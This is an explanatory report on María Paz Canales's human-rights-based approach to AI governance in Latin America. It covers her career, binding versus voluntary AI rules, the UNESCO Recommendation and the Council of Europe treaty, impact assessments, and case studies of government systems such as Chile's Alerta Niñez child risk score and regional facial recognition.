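# María Paz Canales on human-rights-based AI governance from a Latin American perspective

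## Who is María Paz Canales, and what does governing AI by human rights mean?

María Paz Canales is a Chilean lawyer who works on the rules for digital technology. She directed Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, from 2017 to 2021, and now heads policy and advocacy at Global Partners Digital (GPD), a British organisation that works on human rights in technology policy. She argues that governments should govern artificial intelligence (AI) through binding human rights obligations, judge it by its effects on unequal societies, and write the rules with the people it affects. Digital rights, her field, are ordinary human rights, such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment, applied to the internet, databases and software.

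### From competition law to AI policy

Canales studied law at the University of Chile and belonged to the team that founded Derechos Digitales in 2005, according to CircleID's *Maria Paz Canales*. Early in her career, she spent seven years as an associate at the Chilean law firm Ferrada Nehme, where she worked on intellectual property, regulation and competition in markets such as banking, telecommunications, public transport and energy. In 2015 she completed a Master of Laws at the University of California, Berkeley, with a certificate in law and technology, and spent the summer as a Google Policy Fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. She then spent a year as a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Maria Paz Canales*, she researched how to regulate technologies and business models that disrupt traditional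 markets.

She became executive director of Derechos Digitales in 2017. The post brought her seats on international bodies, listed in the World Health Organization biography *Maria Paz Canales*. From 2019 to 2021 she sat on the multistakeholder advisory group of the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy that makes no binding decisions. The group includes civil society, companies and technical experts as well as governments. From 2017 to 2022 she also served on the programme committee of the forum's Latin American and Caribbean counterpart.

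Canales came to AI through health as well as policing and welfare. In 2019 the WHO set up an expert group on the ethics and governance of AI in medicine and invited Derechos Digitales, represented by Canales, to join. According to Derechos Digitales' *Reporte anual 2019*, the group's first publication was guidance in 2020 on contact-tracing phone apps for the COVID-19 pandemic. In the same year she published a chapter on AI in Latin America.

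Canales left the directorship of Derechos Digitales on 1 September 2021, and Jamila Venturini and J. Carlos Lara took over as co-directors. Derechos Digitales' *The Start of a New Cycle* announced that she would stay to work on international policy, and Bot Populi's *María Paz Canales* gives her title in that period as Global Policy Advisor. By September 2023 she was Head of Legal, Policy and Research at Global Partners Digital (GPD), a title she still held in 2024. GPD's *Maria Paz Canales* later listed her as co-Head of Policy and Advocacy, and by October 2026 GPD listed her as sole Head. Her areas there, which include the subjects of her first job, are data protection, AI, freedom of expression, competition and intellectual property.

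Global Partners Digital (GPD) publishes some texts under Canales's name and many without it, which matters when working out what she herself thinks. On 19 September 2023, GPD published *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023) unsigned. A week later, CircleID, a website for the internet industry, published most of the same text under her byline as *What Would a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance Look Like?* (2023). The five principles in it are therefore both GPD's policy and a position she signed. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), a draft study of international AI bodies by GPD and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, is joint work. GPD's unsigned statements give the organisation's position, though she may have contributed to them.

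### Derechos Digitales and Global Partners Digital

Derechos Digitales is an independent non-profit with roots in Santiago and staff from more than ten countries. It does research, explains technology policy to the public and lobbies legislatures, courts and companies. In 2025, the group challenged a new intelligence law before Ecuador's Constitutional Court and spoke in Chile's Chamber of Deputies about regulating deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI (Wahnish, 2026, *Anual Report 2025*).

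It also gives money away. A Rapid Response Fund pays for urgent work by activists and organisations, and a Digital Rights Fund supports longer projects. The figures in Wahnish (2026), in *Memoria anual 2025*, show how far demand runs ahead of supply:

| Fund, 2025 | Applications | Grantees | Countries | Amount (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response Fund | 77 | 16 | 10 | more than 90,000 |
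| Digital Rights Fund | 118 | 9 | 8 | more than 40,000 |

Derechos Digitales gets most of its income from foundations and development agencies. In 2019, under Canales, its budget was about $544,000. The Ford Foundation provided 52%, Canada's International Development Research Centre 18%, and Google 1.3%. The Canadian money funded a research programme that ran until 2021 and focused particularly on groups that already face discrimination. One of its three strands was "artificial intelligence and inclusion". The organisation's income fell from 1.19 billion Chilean pesos in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*, to 1.03 billion in 2025. The Mott Foundation's *General Purposes* grant provides $200,000 over 2026 and 2027. Outside auditors check the accounts, according to Derechos Digitales' *How We Are Funded*.

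Global Partners Digital (GPD) works mainly on international negotiations. It analyses draft laws and treaties, trains diplomats, officials and campaigners, and lobbies in UN and regional processes. It has supported or partnered with more than 50 civil society organisations (non-governmental, non-commercial groups) in over 30 countries of the Global South, which covers Latin America, Africa and much of Asia. It also houses the support unit of the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments that promotes human rights online, though the unit has a neutral role. GPD calls itself a "social purpose company" and is not a charity. Its executive director, Lea Kaspar, has been a company director since January 2017, according to Companies House's *GLOBAL PARTNERS DIGITAL LIMITED*.

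GPD's current and past funders include the British, Dutch and Swiss foreign ministries, the US State Department, the Ford Foundation, Google and Meta. GPD tries to change the positions of some of these governments, and the rules would bind Google and Meta. GPD says it accepts only funding that lets it maintain its independence. Its list of funders doesn't include amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much the companies contribute. Derechos Digitales, by contrast, published each funder's share for 2019.

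The two organisations had ties long before Canales moved. GPD backed a Derechos Digitales project on Chile's computer crime bill in 2018 and 2019, and supplied 2.3% of the Chilean group's 2019 budget, or roughly $12,000. GPD still lists Derechos Digitales among its Latin American partners.

### What the law asks of states and companies

International human rights law consists of treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil people's rights. Its core treaties are two UN covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Later treaties cover particular groups, including women, children, migrant workers and people with disabilities. Most Latin American states have also joined the American Convention on Human Rights, and many accept the rulings of the Inter-American Court in San José, Costa Rica.

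The three verbs describe different duties of the state. Respecting a right means not violating it, so police may not jail someone because of an unreliable face match. Protecting it means stopping others from violating it, for instance by enforcing a data protection law against banks and app makers. Fulfilling it means taking active steps, such as opening an office where people can challenge automated decisions to deny them benefits.

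The older treaties don't mention AI, but they apply to it because they protect people against a harm whatever tool causes it. Global Partners Digital's 2023 text gives examples of AI both serving and endangering human rights. Software that reads medical data can serve the right to life by helping doctors diagnose a deadly disease early, but software that wrongly turns a refugee away at a border can endanger that right. Facial recognition can find a missing person or lead to a wrongful arrest. Equality is at stake in all of these cases, because a system that learns from records of past discrimination tends to repeat it. The concern extends to automated decision-making systems (software that makes or supports decisions about people) whether or not they use machine learning, since a crude scoring formula can deny someone a benefit as effectively as a neural network can.

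Human rights treaties bind states but generally do not bind companies directly. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address that gap. Under them, states must protect people from abuse by companies, companies must respect human rights, and people who suffer harm must have access to a remedy. A company should publicly commit to respecting human rights, find out whom its products and business partners may harm, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report on it. Lawyers call this process human rights due diligence. Chatham House, a London policy institute, recommends that AI companies adopt it and bring human rights specialists into their ethics teams.

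A common tool for this is a human rights impact assessment, a structured study of how a system affects people's rights, done before and during its use. If a company sells a city software that ranks families for housing aid, an assessment would examine which families the software ranks too low, why, and whether they can appeal. Under the Guiding Principles, the company should take these findings seriously even though the city makes the final decision.

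### Binding and non-binding rules

The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, so a company that ignores them breaks no law unless a national legislature has written them into law. Most arguments about AI governance involve the same distinction between binding and non-binding rules. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a state that breaks it violates international law, though enforcement varies widely. The Inter-American Court can order a state to compensate a victim, while the UN committees that oversee the covenants can only publish findings and press governments to act. A recommendation sets out what states ought to do and may shape national laws or give campaigners something to cite, but a state that disregards it breaches no legal duty.

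International agreements on AI now include both binding and non-binding ones. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature, which countries outside Europe may also join. The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation from the same month, is non-binding. In the report by Wahnish, Venturini and Lara complain that its implementation "still lacks binding mechanisms for states".

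Human rights law is binding, but its wording can be vague, and writers on the subject disagree about how much guidance it gives. Chatham House credits it with "clarity and specificity", wide international acceptance and existing means of oversight. Canales concedes in her CircleID article that the obligations are "often broadly worded" and hard to apply to new technologies. Su (2022) sees a role for human rights in AI governance but advises "tempered expectations". Distinguishing the wording of a right from the method for applying it resolves part of the disagreement. A city council can learn very little about cameras from the word "privacy" alone, but courts use a much more definite method to decide when a state may limit privacy.

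### When a state may limit a right

A few rights, such as freedom from torture, are absolute, and no purpose justifies limiting them. Most of the rights that AI affects, including privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, can be limited, but the state must justify each limit. The limit must be lawful, meaning that a clear and public law authorises it. It must be necessary for a legitimate aim such as public safety, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve that aim. It must also be proportionate, meaning that its benefit outweighs the harm to people's rights. A limit that fails any of these requirements violates the right. The wording of these requirements varies between treaties. For example, the UN covenant's article on privacy forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, but the UN Human Rights Committee interprets "arbitrary" to include interference that is unnecessary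 or disproportionate.

A hypothetical city wants to reduce phone thefts in its bus station. The police propose cameras that compare every passenger's face with a list of wanted suspects. About 40,000 people pass through each day, and on average two of them are on the list. The supplier says the software wrongly matches one innocent passenger in a thousand.

The plan is not *lawful*. The mayor has signed a purchase contract, but no statute allows the police to scan faces in public, and that alone is enough to stop the plan. To fix this, the legislature would have to pass a law that sets out who may go on the list, how long the police may keep the images and who supervises them.

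Suppose the legislature passes such a law. The cameras must still be *necessary*. Preventing theft is a legitimate aim, but police records show that most thefts happen on two dark platforms after eight in the evening. Better lighting and two guards might reduce thefts as much as the cameras would, without scanning anybody. The city has to try these measures or show with evidence why they would fail, and it isn't enough to say that the cameras are modern.

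Even if the lights and guards fail, the plan must still be *proportionate*. If the software wrongly matches one passenger in a thousand, a station with 40,000 passengers a day will have 40 false alarms a day. Even if it never misses a suspect, guards will stop about 40 innocent people to find two suspects. If the errors fall mostly on darker-skinned passengers, the plan is also discriminatory. Some people will avoid the station on the day of a protest because they don't want the police to know they attended. These are serious harms to accept for the sake of reducing phone theft, and a court would probably reject the plan.

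Other designs could get a different result. Ordinary cameras on the two platforms, with no face matching and footage that the police delete after a week, would have a good chance of passing. A judge's order to search for one kidnapped child over 48 hours would be a closer case than the permanent scan, because the aim is more important and the intrusion shorter. In both schemes that use matching, a guard would look at each alarm before acting on it. Canales treats this as a "hybrid" decision in her article, and would have the city tell the person stopped that software had picked them out, so that they could contest the decision.

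All of this takes evidence about one system in one place. Red lines instead prohibit outright any AI system or use whose risk to human rights no safeguard can make acceptable. In her article, Canales accepts red lines in principle, along with temporary bans, and suggests social scoring and biometric systems that lead to mass surveillance as possible candidates. If a country prohibited live face matching in public places, the city could still install lights and ordinary cameras, but its police could not scan passengers' faces, no matter how many phones went missing.

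## Why does she say that ethics principles are not enough?

By early 2020, governments, companies and international bodies had issued more than 80 sets of principles, guidelines or technical standards for AI. Many consisted of ethics principles, which are voluntary statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, that no court or regulator enforces. In *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About AI?*, Canales (2020) argued that Latin America needed more than such principles, and one part of the chapter is headed "Ethics Is Not Enough".

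### The argument of the 2020 chapter

Canales begins by extending her argument beyond AI to simpler software that processes large amounts of data and helps officials make decisions. Most of what Latin American governments were announcing as AI was software of this kind.

She then asks what a system is for. Governments usually want either to spend public money more efficiently or to help people exercise their rights. The two aims are compatible, but officials don't always consider both. A ministry that only wants to process benefit claims more cheaply could succeed while turning away more people who qualify. If the government states its aim openly, citizens can ask whether the software would achieve it and whether something else would do less harm. She says the right answer will sometimes be to drop the technology. Courts ask similar questions when they test whether a limit on a right is necessary,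 but Canales wants the public to ask them before the government buys anything.

She next points out that Latin America has the most unequal distribution of wealth of any region, and that discrimination by gender, race and income affects everyday decisions there. Public records reflect those decisions, so automating on the basis of these records would mean "conditioning the future to our past of discrimination and inequality". She gives no error rates or audits for particular systems, so officials have a reason to check their data but can't tell from her argument how distorted it is.

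Canales calls ethics a starting point that does not satisfy the duties governments already have under human rights treaties and their own constitutions. A government's AI system will affect people's rights even if its purpose is good and its data is decent. If a health ministry signs a fairness pledge, for example, its duties to patients stay the same, and patients gain no new way to claim what they are owed.

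That is why appeal and redress matter so much to her. The systems she has in mind help decide who gets social protection, how courts resolve disputes and whether people facing prosecution go free. Most of the people affected are vulnerable and in no position to refuse them. She argues that if these people can't appeal or claim reparation, the systems reinforce the injustices that made them vulnerable. She therefore wants regulation, though she leaves its form open and says it can be "creative, multidisciplinary and flexible".

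Officials, engineers and journalists had often asked Canales whether data protection law would be enough. Part of her answer was that the laws of the time were weak. In 2020 Bolivia and Ecuador had no data protection statute, Brazil and Paraguay had no independent authority to enforce theirs, and Chile's authority could not supervise private organisations. Legislatures can fix all of that, but her other objection would apply even to a good law, because data protection mostly deals with individuals and their records, while many of the harms fall on whole groups.

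Suppose a city uses software to recommend where to build its next clinic, based on clinic attendance. Attendance is low in one poor district because no bus goes to the existing clinic, so the software recommends building elsewhere. The whole district loses out, even though nobody has leaked or misused a patient's file and no resident has an error to correct.

Chatham House is wary of answering such cases with new group rights because it fears they could displace individual ones. It thinks existing rules on discrimination and fair process can protect groups. Canales asks for more attention to the collective side of existing rights, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They may differ more on enforcement, where the law professor Yuval Shany gives Canales some support. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) notes that many of AI's harms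 are dispersed and hard to see, which makes procedures centred on individual victims "largely ineffective".

Canales also acknowledges that the human rights framework "is not enough to face social justice issues". For example, a benefits system could pass every legal test and still leave a country's wealth with the same few people. She regards human rights law as a way to control technology, provided that states take economic, social and cultural rights as seriously as civil ones. This is a large concession, because she wants these systems to serve social justice. The law can stop a government from making inequality worse in certain ways, but reducing inequality also takes political decisions, and she relies on democratic debate for those.

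### From the chapter to draft laws

Canales took the argument to Brazil's Senate while she was still at Derechos Digitales. Her slides, *Democracy and fundamental rights*, cite the chapter and open with its question: AI for what, and for whom? She told the senators that references to principles and ethics were not enough, and that a law should set out concrete ways to protect rights, including human rights impact assessments, participatory design, liability, redress and independent oversight.

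She objected to the phrase "guarantee of a progressive adoption" of AI because it makes more AI a goal in itself. She would encourage adoption only where evidence shows that it benefits people. She also objected to calling for human oversight "when necessary" because this doesn't specify who decides when it is necessary.

Canales also goes further in the slides than in the chapter, arguing that fair results depend less on the principles a law affirms than on internet access, devices, digital skills and trained public servants. This standard is harder to meet, since a legislature could pass every clause she wants and still fail people who have no internet connection.

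Canales, who was by then at GPD, based a 2023 talk on the organisation's five principles. They call for regulation based on international human rights law, attention to risk at every stage, open and inclusive development, transparency, and accountability for designers and users who cause harm. In her slides, *Regulación de inteligencia artificial con perspectiva de Derechos Humanos*, she also reviewed an AI bill, which she did not name. She welcomed its ban on systems with unacceptable risks and its general transparency requirements. However, she thought its list of high-risk systems was too short, giving health as an example, and its duty to inform people too narrow, because it left out a system's limitations and the origin of its data. She also wanted legislators to revisit the penalties.

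Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, and Chile's Chamber of Deputies passed one in October 2025. Each bill then went to the other house of its country's legislature. Chile's new data protection law, from December 2024, creates a supervisory agency and takes effect on 1 December 2026.

### How a human rights impact assessment works

The chapter's practical proposal was to assess how systems affect people's rights. Canales wanted public bodies and companies to do this, and also the development agencies that often pay for such systems in Latin America. She later co-wrote a framework for these assessments, *Human Rights Impact Assessment for Digital Public Infrastructure* (Payne and Canales, 2026), which GPD published in June 2026. Digital public infrastructure means shared systems that many services rely on, such as digital identity, payments and population registers. It need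 not involve AI, although governments often automate more decisions when they introduce it.

These systems deserve special care because a fault in one can spread to many services and is hard to undo. Payne and Canales cite reports that Uganda's national identity system, introduced in 2014, excluded more than 500,000 people. They also cite concerns that failures in fingerprint and other biometric checks harmed elderly and rural people most.

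Suppose a government plans to pay pensions only to people who confirm their identity with a fingerprint. In the *planning* stage, assessors find out who will run the system, who will use it and who might be unable to. They also ask whether a less intrusive method would work. Pensioners or their representatives help decide what the assessment covers.

In the second stage, *data collection and risk measurement*, assessors read existing studies, interview people and visit the places where pensioners will use the system. They then judge each risk on five dimensions:

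| Dimension | What assessors would ask about the pension plan |
|---|---|
| Scope | Does a failed check affect only pensions, or also health care and voting? |
| Scale | Must every pensioner use it, or is it voluntary? |
| Reversibility | Can a later payment make up for a month without medicine? |
| Probability | How often do the readers reject worn fingerprints? |
| Proximity | Does a failed check stop the payment automatically, or does a clerk decide? |

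Payne and Canales also work out how each organisation relates to the harm. In the spirit of the UN Guiding Principles, an organisation may cause a harm, contribute to it, be linked to it through its products or business partners, or have no connection to it. In a digital identity system, they class the government agency and the app designer as causes, with a high ability to change the outcome. A bank that only uses the system to check its customers is linked to the harm and has little power over it.

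The third stage is *mitigation*. The government might keep a paper alternative, train clerks to override a failed match and give a named office responsibility for both. Assessors should test the measures with the people who will depend on them, and record trade-offs and dissenting views. *Ongoing evaluation* follows, with public reports, regular reviews and a complaints channel. Payne and Canales compare complaints to canaries because complaints can reveal harm early. If the risks become incompatible with human rights, the government may have to retire the system.

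Some institutions do act on an unfavourable assessment. The UN Development Programme's *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* describes a school that assessed an AI system, considered safeguards and decided not to use it. But the school was free to ignore its own findings, and so is any government that uses GPD's framework voluntarily. Payne and Canales expect the public authorities responsible for a system to lead or commission many of the assessments, and those authorities have a reason to want a favourable result. They also call their work a framework and leave templates, indicators and detailed procedures for later. Without a law that requires publication and outside review, an impact assessment is open to much the same objection that Canales makes to ethics principles. So it makes sense that she included assessments in her list of things for Brazil's law to cover.

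### The UNESCO Recommendation

Canales had doubts about UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI before it was drafted. UNESCO had just announced the project, and Latin American experts had met in São Paulo in December 2019. In her chapter, she asked whether another set of principles was worth the effort, or whether the existing ones gave enough guidance when read with human rights law.

Derechos Digitales still joined UNESCO's regional consultation on 4 and 5 August 2020 and stayed involved in the drafting, though its own account doesn't describe what it argued there. While UNESCO's work continued, the organisation wrote in *Consideraciones críticas sobre el borrador de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, its comments on Chile's draft AI policy, that ethical principles, unlike human rights, are not universally agreed frameworks. The comments don't carry Canales's name, so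 this is the organisation's position.

The Recommendation that states adopted in November 2021 is better than her doubts might suggest. Its first value is respect for human rights. It recommends that governments adopt a regulatory framework for ethical impact assessments, particularly by public authorities, with external review and public access where appropriate. It also recommends that they investigate and redress harms through "strong enforcement mechanisms". Canales quoted both passages to Brazil's senators, using a voluntary text to argue for a binding one. UNESCO (2022) also wrote about the Recommendation to the commission of jurists drafting Brazil's bill.

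The Recommendation contains much of what she wanted in 2020, but it isn't binding, so someone wrongly refused a benefit by software can't enforce it in court. UNESCO's instrument for measuring a country's capacity to govern AI can help a government find gaps in its laws, but it doesn't show whether people harmed by AI get redress.

### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a harder test because it is a binding treaty on AI and human rights. It requires states to assess risks, provide remedies for human rights violations and give people a way to challenge decisions. GPD followed the talks from early on as an observer, first in the committee that studied the idea and then in the one that negotiated the text. A Council of Europe presentation lists GPD among 68 observers from civil society, business and academia.

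Observers could speak in plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but governments kept them out of the drafting group and gave them little time to respond. GPD spoke at plenaries and helped draft and sign joint statements. It wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and companies equally, and opposed blanket exemptions for national security. Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19 and others made the same two demands in an *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024) on 5 March, shortly before the talks ended.

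They lost most of both arguments. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, refused binding rules for private companies. According to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, the US wanted the treaty to cover national security, but the European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree. The final text covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". National security activities fall outside the treaty, on the understanding that they comply with international law, including human rights law. Civil society did win some points, including the duty to assess effects on human rights.

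In its unsigned article *The world’s first treaty on AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital called itself "cautiously optimistic". It warned that "other appropriate measures" could mean non-binding codes or self-regulation. It also regretted that the treaty has no separate provisions on labour, health or the environment and no red lines, since states must consider bans but need not impose any.

The declarations so far support the worry about uneven protection. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures.

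By 23 October 2026, more than two years after it opened for signature, the treaty had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and Albania became the latest signatory a month later. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay observed the negotiations, but of these only Uruguay has signed.

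### The case for voluntary rules

That record supports the case for voluntary rules. UNESCO's Recommendation took about two years from announcement to adoption and applies to all 194 UNESCO members. The Council of Europe began preparatory work in 2019 and still has no treaty in force. Governments sign voluntary texts more readily because they risk less, and they can revise them more easily when the technology changes. In the Council of Europe's 2021 consultation, a minority of respondents, mostly from companies and technical communities, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fail to keep up with it.

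Shany's reason for starting with voluntary rules is different, and harder for human rights lawyers to dismiss. He thinks existing human rights law lacks norms specific enough for AI, is hard to apply to opaque systems and does not govern AI companies effectively. He would like an international AI bill of human rights, but recommends developing it through informal processes for now. On this view, states use voluntary texts to work out what a future binding rule should say.

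Chatham House replies that ethics is too malleable to hold anyone to account. Companies can use it to improve their reputations, and attention to ethics may weaken the demand for law. Chatham House also disputes the supposed advantages of ethics. Every state is already party to some of the core human rights treaties, so governments don't need to negotiate a new agreement before applying them to AI. Courts can also adapt. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, recently developed new tests for the mass interception of online communications.

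The reply is convincing for governments. A ministry that uses software to refuse benefits already has legal duties to the people it refuses, and those duties still apply while better principles are being developed. The reply is weaker for companies, which human rights treaties generally don't bind directly. Shany finds that some major AI companies have only very general human rights policies and tend not to offer independent complaints procedures. The Council of Europe negotiators could have narrowed that gap, but they chose flexible terms to attract more countries. By October 2026 the treaty had only one ratification, so they had given up much of its force over companies without yet gaining the wide membership they wanted. For now, people harmed by a company's AI depend mainly on national law, so the details of bills like Brazil's and Chile's matter more than another international statement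 of values.

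## What has AI in public services and surveillance done in Latin America?

In 2019, while Canales was its director, Derechos Digitales began a research programme on AI and inclusion. Its researchers studied how Latin American governments were using AI and how that affected people's rights. They examined one system at a time, largely using public documents and information requests. Their work supplied some of the evidence on particular systems that Canales's 2020 chapter lacked.

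*Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026) summarises ten of the case studies for the freedom of expression rapporteur of the Organization of American States. The first studies came out in 2021. Others followed in 2022 and 2024, after Canales left the directorship.

### Ten systems in seven countries

| Country | System | Purpose | Main findings |
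|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Boti | Answers residents' questions in Buenos Aires | Vague reasons for collecting data |
| Brazil | National Employment System | Profiles workers and matches them with jobs | Workers can't contest their profiles |
| Brazil | Emergency Aid | Chose who received pandemic payments | No human review or administrative appeal |
| Chile | Alerta Niñez | Ranks children by risk | Little public documentation, no public participation |
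| Chile | Urban Crime Prediction System | Directs police patrols | Data that exaggerate crime in some districts, no outside audit |
| Colombia | Fiscal Watson | Links similar criminal complaints | Unknown data sources and accuracy |
| Colombia | PretorIA | Helps the Constitutional Court sort petitions | No harm to privacy, little public explanation |
| Mexico | SATPE | Predicts who will drop out of school in Guanajuato | More awareness among staff, no fall in dropout |
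| Paraguay | EmpleaPY | Helps match jobseekers with vacancies | No privacy policy or public impact study |
| Uruguay | CoronavirusUY | Gave pandemic advice and contact alerts | Limited reach among people without good internet access |

Brazil's Emergency Aid programme shows why Canales cares so much about appeals. The app opened on 7 April 2020, more than 22 million people registered within a day, and payments began on 9 April. The programme eventually reached 67.8 million people. A state company, Dataprev, selected them by cross-checking government databases, and no official reviewed the results. Anyone wrongly left out had to go to court. Applicants also had to confirm their identity by text message or other electronic means, which was difficult for indigenous and other traditional communities with poor mobile coverage. But slow manual checks would have hurt people who needed money for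 food, so the case supports adding an appeal more than it supports giving up automation.

PretorIA is much less worrying. Colombians can petition any judge to protect their fundamental rights, and the Constitutional Court picks some of these cases to review. PretorIA searches and summarises the files but makes no predictions or decisions. An error might lead the court to overlook a petition. PretorIA grew out of the court's trial of Prometea, which prosecutors in Buenos Aires developed to draft opinions in routine cases. Colombia's prosecutors developed a riskier tool, Prisma, which estimates whether a suspect will reoffend. These estimates inform requests for detention before trial, so an error could help put someone in jail.

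Secrecy is the most common problem in the ten studies. IBM's intellectual property, for example, keeps outsiders from learning how Fiscal Watson works, and Colombia's prosecutors don't publish results that would show whether it helps. Mantilla and Camacho also conclude that no country in the region has adequate laws on how the state buys and uses AI.

Colombia has come closest. After a Constitutional Court ruling, two oversight bodies issued a directive in September 2025 that binds public agencies. Agencies must analyse a system's impact before using it, publish what it does and what data it uses, and give people a contact for objections. Chile's Transparency Council has only issued recommendations, in 2024. It reviewed central government agencies in September 2025 and found gaps in what they disclose about systems that affect access to subsidies, benefits and services, according to Radio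 Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). This contradicts Mantilla and Camacho's claim that the Council had not monitored whether agencies follow the recommendations.

### Alerta Niñez, a risk score for children

Chile's Alerta Niñez ("Child Alert") estimates which children are most likely to have their rights violated, so that local offices can offer their families help early. *The Child Alert System* (Valderrama, 2021), written for Derechos Digitales, traces its history using tender documents, purchase orders and information requests. Key officials at the social development ministry refused to be interviewed.

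The ministry put the work out to tender in September 2018 and received one bid, from Chile's Adolfo Ibáñez University and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology. The price was 159 million pesos, about $231,000. The lead researcher, Rhema Vaithianathan, had managed the development of a well-known child protection model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. She spoke at a seminar with ministry officials while the tender was open, and Valderrama thinks the process looks tailored to the sole bidder. The scoring criteria covered experience, method and price but set no minimum standards for ethics or transparency.

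The developers used records of about 3.9 million children who were under 16 in June 2016. They assembled 280 variables for each child:

| Source | Variables |
|---|---|
| SENAME, the state child protection and youth justice service | 75 |
| Education ministry | 57 |
| Chile Crece Contigo, a programme for pregnancy and early childhood | 39 |
| Census data on the neighbourhood | 37 |
| Household welfare register | 32 |
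| Crime near the home | 24 |
| Civil registry | 16 |

The developers couldn't observe every violation of a child's rights, so they predicted contact with SENAME over the next two years instead. The models best predicted one form of contact, a child's separation from their family. The developers chose LASSO regression, a statistical method that weights useful variables and drops those that add little. It scored between 0.88 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

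Those scores make the list a social worker would receive sound more accurate than it is. The developers found that 40% to 78% of the children who were later separated from their families had been among the 5% with the highest scores, depending on the model and age group. For 100,000 children, the top 5% is a list of 5,000 names. If 400 of the 100,000 were separated within two years, the list would include about 310 of them even at the 78% rate, along with about 4,690 children who stayed with their families. Some of those 4,690 might still need help, but the developers' report didn't give the false positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how many visits would be unnecessary.

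The prototype also detected risk better among poorer children, because their families use more public services and leave more records, and it could miss children in richer homes. Dropping the SENAME variables made most of the models less accurate. The developers saw the bias as tolerable because a high score leads to an offer of voluntary help and carries no penalty. They are right that this differs from a score used to jail someone, but a family that never asked for help may still find the offer intrusive or humiliating.

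A coordinator at the local children's office receives the ranked list and divides the cases among case managers. A manager tries three times in ten working days to reach the family and invite them to take part. If they accept, the manager visits the home, assesses their needs with a standard questionnaire and agrees a plan with them that lasts up to four months. If they refuse, the office moves to the next name. Staff don't have to follow the ranking, and they also receive alerts from health programmes and local professionals. Even so, the predictive tool had identified about 57% of the children receiving help in November 2020.

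Families can refuse the help, but Valderrama found no procedure for repairing the harm if the score was wrong. They may sign a consent form during the visit, after the system has scored the child. The form authorises the use of data "necessary for the targeting of services" and doesn't mention a predictive score. Valderrama's fact sheet on the system records no public participation and no human rights impact assessment. The developers had recommended informed consent, a way to opt out, and a public document explaining whether families could see and correct their data.

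Derechos Digitales had some connection to the developers. They interviewed only five Chilean experts or groups, and one interview was with two people from Derechos Digitales. One of the two, Patricio Velasco, later helped coordinate the research programme that published Valderrama's study. The study discloses both the interview and his role in the programme.

In 2020 officials said that the Spanish firm Eticas was auditing the tool for bias with funding from the Inter-American Development Bank. They gave Valderrama no results and cited the system's "pilot" status when they declined to share other information. Outside scrutiny would be most useful during a pilot, because the ministry can still change the design easily.

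The local offices have since become permanent. Law 21.430 created them, and the Ministerio de Desarrollo Social y Familia (2026) is extending them in stages to all 345 municipalities. Rules on their procedures took effect in August 2024, and the law requires outside evaluation as they expand, according to the Defensoría de la Niñez's *Balance inicial de la implementación OLN* (2025). It isn't clear whether the offices still use the score.

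### Facial recognition

Alerta Niñez offers its subjects something, whereas Latin American governments use most of the facial recognition they have bought only to watch people in public. In 2021 Al Sur, a consortium of digital rights groups that includes Derechos Digitales, published Venturini and Garay's survey of these systems, *Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*. Canales reviewed the text but did not write it.

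Researchers in nine countries filled in the same form for each system in April and May 2021, using information requests, interviews, press reports and official websites. They covered only systems that were part of public policy and left out those in shops, shopping centres and private banks. They found 38 systems: ten in Chile, six in Brazil, five in Colombia, four in Argentina, three each in Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama and Paraguay, and one in Peru. Of these, 22 were active, and only seven dated from before 2018.

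Thirty served public security and 31 watched public spaces; many did both. Ten controlled access to economic and social rights, such as state benefits. In Brazil, for example, pensioners could prove they were still alive by sending a selfie, which the system compared with their photo on file. This checks one person's claimed identity, whereas a street camera scans everyone who passes to identify them.

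Authorities cited a legal basis for 14 of the 38 systems, and most of those rules dealt with something else, such as ordinary video cameras. Only two systems involved public participation beforehand, and three had an external audit or plans for one. According to TEDIC's *Con mi Cara No*, Paraguay later bought cameras for football stadiums under a $1.73 million agreement that the company ITTI signed in October 2023, months before the law that allows them.

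Many of the suppliers were foreign. The French company IDEMIA worked in at least four of the countries. Dahua, a Chinese company under US sanctions over its role in the persecution of Muslims in Xinjiang, won a contract worth about $29 million in the Mexican state of Coahuila. Huawei supplied a Panamanian security centre that the Chinese government paid for. The survey found the most systems in Chile, but researchers could identify the suppliers of only one of them because public bodies were slow to answer.

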